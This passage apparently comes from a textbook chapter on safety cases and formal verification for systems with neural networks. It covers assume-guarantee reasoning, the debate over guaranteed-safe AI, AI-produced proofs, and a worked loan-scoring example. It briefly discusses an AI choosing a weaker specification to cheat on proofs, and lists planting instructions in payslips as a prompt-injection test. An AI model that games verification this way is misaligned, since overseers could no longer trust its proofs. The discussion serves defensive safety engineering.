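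| Certified accuracy almost equal to ordinary accuracy at a large radius | A Lipschitz constant that is too small |
| A positive radius for an input whose top scores tie | A faulty comparison between classes |
| Outputs that are infinite or "not a number" | Overflow, which can also make a faulty check pass |
| Almost no certificates after conversion to 16 bits | A rounding bound larger than the margins, even if the model behaves as before |
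| "Unknown" or a timeout from a verifier | An undecided case, which the reviewer should count as unproved |

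## Combining guarantees and trained behaviour in one safety argument

The acceptance procedure checks one guarantee in one deployed model. Most real systems combine several models with ordinary programs, and the guarantee for one part often depends on how another part behaves. For instance, the filter that keeps a machine's position above 1 relies on a sensor to report that position accurately. Engineers set out such dependencies in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

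### Assumptions become requirements

Assume-guarantee reasoning proves something about a whole system one part at a time. Write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that component M ensures property P whenever the rest of the system satisfies assumption A. The simplest rule is:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ holds and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together ensure P.

So whatever the proof about M₁ has to assume becomes the requirement for M₂.

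Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply the rule to an aircraft that taxis itself using a camera. M₁ is the steering controller and the aircraft's motion. M₂ is the camera and the network that estimates the aircraft's position from the camera's images. P is the property that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The researchers first check M₁ with perfect estimates, which exposes faults in the controller itself. A program then works backwards from the unsafe states and rules out every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences form the weakest possible assumption, which a perception system satisfies exactly when the whole aircraft is safe.

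In a simplified version, the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, and engineers have proved that the controller keeps the estimated distance within 8 metres. The true distance is then at most 8 metres plus the error in the estimate, so the network's estimate must never be off by more than 2 metres.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove such a requirement for the network, partly because nobody can model every image that a camera might take. Testing gives much weaker evidence. If 10,000 independent images produce no error above 2 metres, the error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so the test is consistent with about 11 bad estimates an hour. One bad estimate may not put the aircraft on the grass, but the proof no longer covers what happens next. In general,

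probability of an unsafe outcome ≤ probability that an assumption fails,

and if there are several assumptions, their probabilities of failure add up. Proving the controller correct removes its own faults from the total but does nothing about the network's errors.

A runtime monitor can help by checking the sequence of estimates and intervening as soon as one falls outside the assumption. Since it has no access to the true position, it has to reject any sequence that could be dangerous from some position, so it will sometimes intervene needlessly. Grese and Pasareanu suggest another kind of guard, in which a controller uses proved regions around data points to determine how far to trust a prediction. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) instead replaces the network with a record of how often it gives each output in each true state,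 and calculates the risk for the whole system. The calculation is rigorous, but its result holds only while the network keeps making errors at the recorded rates.

A company often buys a component and has to build on the supplier's safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through this situation for a fictional robot maker, which adds its own functions where the supplier's argument falls short. Proofs can be part of the evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges them by whether they are sound, whether the verified model matches the system as built, and whether a reader can trace the assumptions.

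### Can guarantees cover real-world harm?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of argument to powerful AI systems. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

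They argue that testing can't give enough confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that strong proofs are out of reach for the harms that matter most, because a proof is about symbols and the harm happens in the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but that didn't prove the rover would land safely. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave about four-fifths of the risk in place. To predict exactly whether a new virus is harmful, he says,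 someone would have to simulate a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered just 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the proposal hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong, and also points out that even a small language model has far too many weights for today's verifiers.

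Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has replied to both critics. She argues that a world model has to be sound rather than exact, meaning that it must include everything that can happen, even if it also includes things that can't. The corrected safety filter does this by allowing for any drift up to 0.6 without predicting the actual drift. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and refusing to make the DNA if so. That would also block some useful gene therapies, but nobody would have to simulate a body. She agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about the size of networks, but answers that the proofs would concern the world model and the AI's checked outputs, not the weights of a large model. She adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one involves writing them down where others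 can inspect them.

Ammann's reply is convincing about exactness, but it doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because someone still has to know that the model leaves nothing out. The virus rule shows how hard that is. Dickson notes that DNA can also do harm if someone inserts it into a person's cells by gene editing, which a check on how viruses enter cells would miss. An engineer can measure the largest drift in a motor, but nobody knows how to bound what a paragraph might lead its readers to do. The two sides disagree less about particular cases than the general argument suggests. Dickson accepts proofs about code, and Ammann doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open. She proposes it for systems such as power grids and supply chains.

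### Proofs get cheaper, specifications don't

One test of the proposal is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's original aim, which was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped a plan to train specialised models because general models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a funding call for systems that control physical processes and turned mainly to cybersecurity. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely.

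ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method. Still, the programme has moved to the area where the critics' objections are weakest. A world model for software mostly describes how a processor carries out instructions, which chip designers have already documented.

Formal proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines and show that no input of up to 64 MB can make the tested code fail. Claude has also written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's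 Last Theorem, which Anthropic says took 11 days.

The libraries' specifications were unusually easy to obtain, because the team converted them from existing tests and "doesn't crash" means much the same for any library. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with a harder kind of fault, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do. A lending program that charges interest twice has such a bug, but could still be proven never to crash.

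Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. One of their examples uses the deliberately false claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). An AI system translated it into formal language but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In a study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original mathematics.

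In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said he hoped AI systems would find it much harder to cheat on proofs than on tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true if a person has fixed the statement to prove, but an AI that also writes the statement can choose a weaker one. Ammann similarly writes in a 2026 thesis that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully.

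Those assumptions include that the underlying software works correctly. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the runtime that a verified compression program relied on. An audit published by the Ethereum Foundation is a good model for a safety case because it lists the assumptions behind a machine-checked proof, starting with the correctness of the proof checker.

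For systems that contain neural networks, proofs that are easy to produce are most useful for the ordinary code around the network, such as the 2,000 lines of Python that apply Murray's rounding theorems or the interpreter that enforces an agent's labels. They don't define what counts as a dangerous request, and they can't show that a camera's estimates stay within 2 metres.

### A lending service

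Suppose a lender wants to automate small loans. Applicants upload payslips and can ask an assistant for help. A language model with no access to tools reads the monthly income from each payslip, and a credit register supplies the monthly debt payments D. A network turns these and other details z into a score s between 0 and 1. An ordinary program approves applications that score at least 0.60 and sets the monthly repayment m.

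The four screening questions show that the lender can build in five of its eight requirements. In the table, I is the applicant's true income and Î is the income the model reads.

| Requirement | Formal statement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Income direction | s(I′, D, z) ≥ s(I, D, z) whenever I′ ≥ I | Built in: Lipschitz network plus a linear term |
| Stability | Changing I by $50 moves s by at most 0.01 | Built in: the same network, with λ = 0.0001 per dollar |
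| Affordable loans | D + m ≤ 0.4·I for every loan offered | Built in: a program clips m to at most 0.4(Î − 50) − D, and offers no loan if that isn't positive |
| Sex not used | s and m are the same for every value of the attribute if the other inputs are the same | Built in: missing input |
| Documents can't trigger actions | For the same chat, the assistant makes the same tool calls whatever the documents contain | Built in: the planner never reads the documents |
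| Correct reading | Î is within $50 of I for at least 99.9% of payslips | Learned |
| Useful ranking | AUC of at least 0.80 on new borrowers | Learned |
| No help with forgery | None, because nobody can define "help" exactly | Learned |

The second table gives the rest of the argument for each requirement. The tests cover what the guarantee leaves out, and they supplement the acceptance procedure, which the lender repeats after every update.

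| Requirement | Assumptions | Test for the remainder | What to recheck after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income direction | No other input depends on income | Change the income in the raw record, rerun everything and compare | New inputs, and whether an adapter bypasses the constraint |
| Stability | The other inputs stay fixed | Compare decisions based on Î with decisions based on hand-checked income | The Lipschitz bound, especially after pruning or quantization |
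| Affordable loans | Î is within $50 of I, and the register lists every debt | Check the full finances of a sample of borrowers | Every route to an offer, including manual overrides |
| Sex not used | No other input depends on it, including errors in Î | Swap the names on payslips, and compare approval and error rates between groups | Both comparisons, since the model may rely more on proxies |
| Documents can't trigger actions | The interpreter is correct and the chat messages are really the user's | Plant instructions in documents and let the attacker adapt | New tools and changes to the policy |
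| Correct reading | Payslips are genuine and resemble those tested | Check about 3,000 random payslips by hand, and unusual formats separately | The whole test, if the reading model has changed |
| Useful ranking | Future applicants resemble past borrowers | Track repayments, including those of a few randomly approved applicants just below the cutoff | AUC on the newest loans |
| No help with forgery | Test prompts resemble real ones | Have people try to get help, and read a sample of the replies | The whole test, after any change to the assistant |

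The random approvals are there because a lender learns who repays only among the people it approved.

The stability guarantee and the reading test combine by the assume-guarantee rule. If the income the model reads, Î, is within $50 of the true income, I, the score is within 0.01 of what the true income would give. The lender therefore sends scores between 0.59 and 0.61 to a person. A score of 0.61 or more would have been at least 0.60 with the true income, so automatic approval is correct under the lender's rule, and the same reasoning covers refusals below 0.59. But if the reading model is wrong by more than $50 on one payslip in a thousand, up to 100 of 100,000 applications a year may get the wrong automatic decision, and no proof about the scoring network can reduce that number.

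The service cannot itself ensure that the payslips are genuine. The first requirement makes forgery more attractive, because stating a higher income can never lower the score. The lender therefore needs a second source, such as a payroll register. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each once in a thousand cases, both fail together once in a million. The payslips and the register are not fully independent, because an employer who issues false payslips and also files the register entries would defeat both checks.

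Suppose a supplier replaces the language model that reads the payslips. The proofs about the scoring network still hold, but the lender has to repeat the test on 3,000 payslips. If the new model misreads the income on 12 of them by more than $50, its error rate is about 0.4%, and the lender should keep the old model or have people check the incomes.

### Settling a conflict

Suppose the first scoring network reaches an AUC of only 0.77. In past loans, reliability rises steeply between incomes of $2,000 and $2,500 a month, and a good score would rise by 0.20 over that range. The stability requirement allows a slope of at most 0.0002 per dollar, so the score can rise by only 0.10. More training data can't fix this, because the stability requirement conflicts with the accuracy requirement.

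Doubling λ would let the score rise by the full 0.20, but a $50 reading error could then move it by 0.02. To keep its automatic decisions correct, the lender can require the reading model to be accurate to within $25, which brings the largest resulting error in the score back to 0.01. Or it can keep the reading model as it is and send scores between 0.58 and 0.62 to a person.

The lender finds from its existing test results that 0.6% of readings are wrong by more than $25, six times the permitted rate. It therefore chooses the wider band and changes the stability requirement to 0.02. If 3% of applicants fell in the old band, roughly 6% will fall in the new one, so staff will have to do about twice as many manual reviews. The safety case should record this reasoning next to the numbers. Otherwise a manager who later narrows the band to save staff time may not realise that the automatic decisions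 depend on its width.
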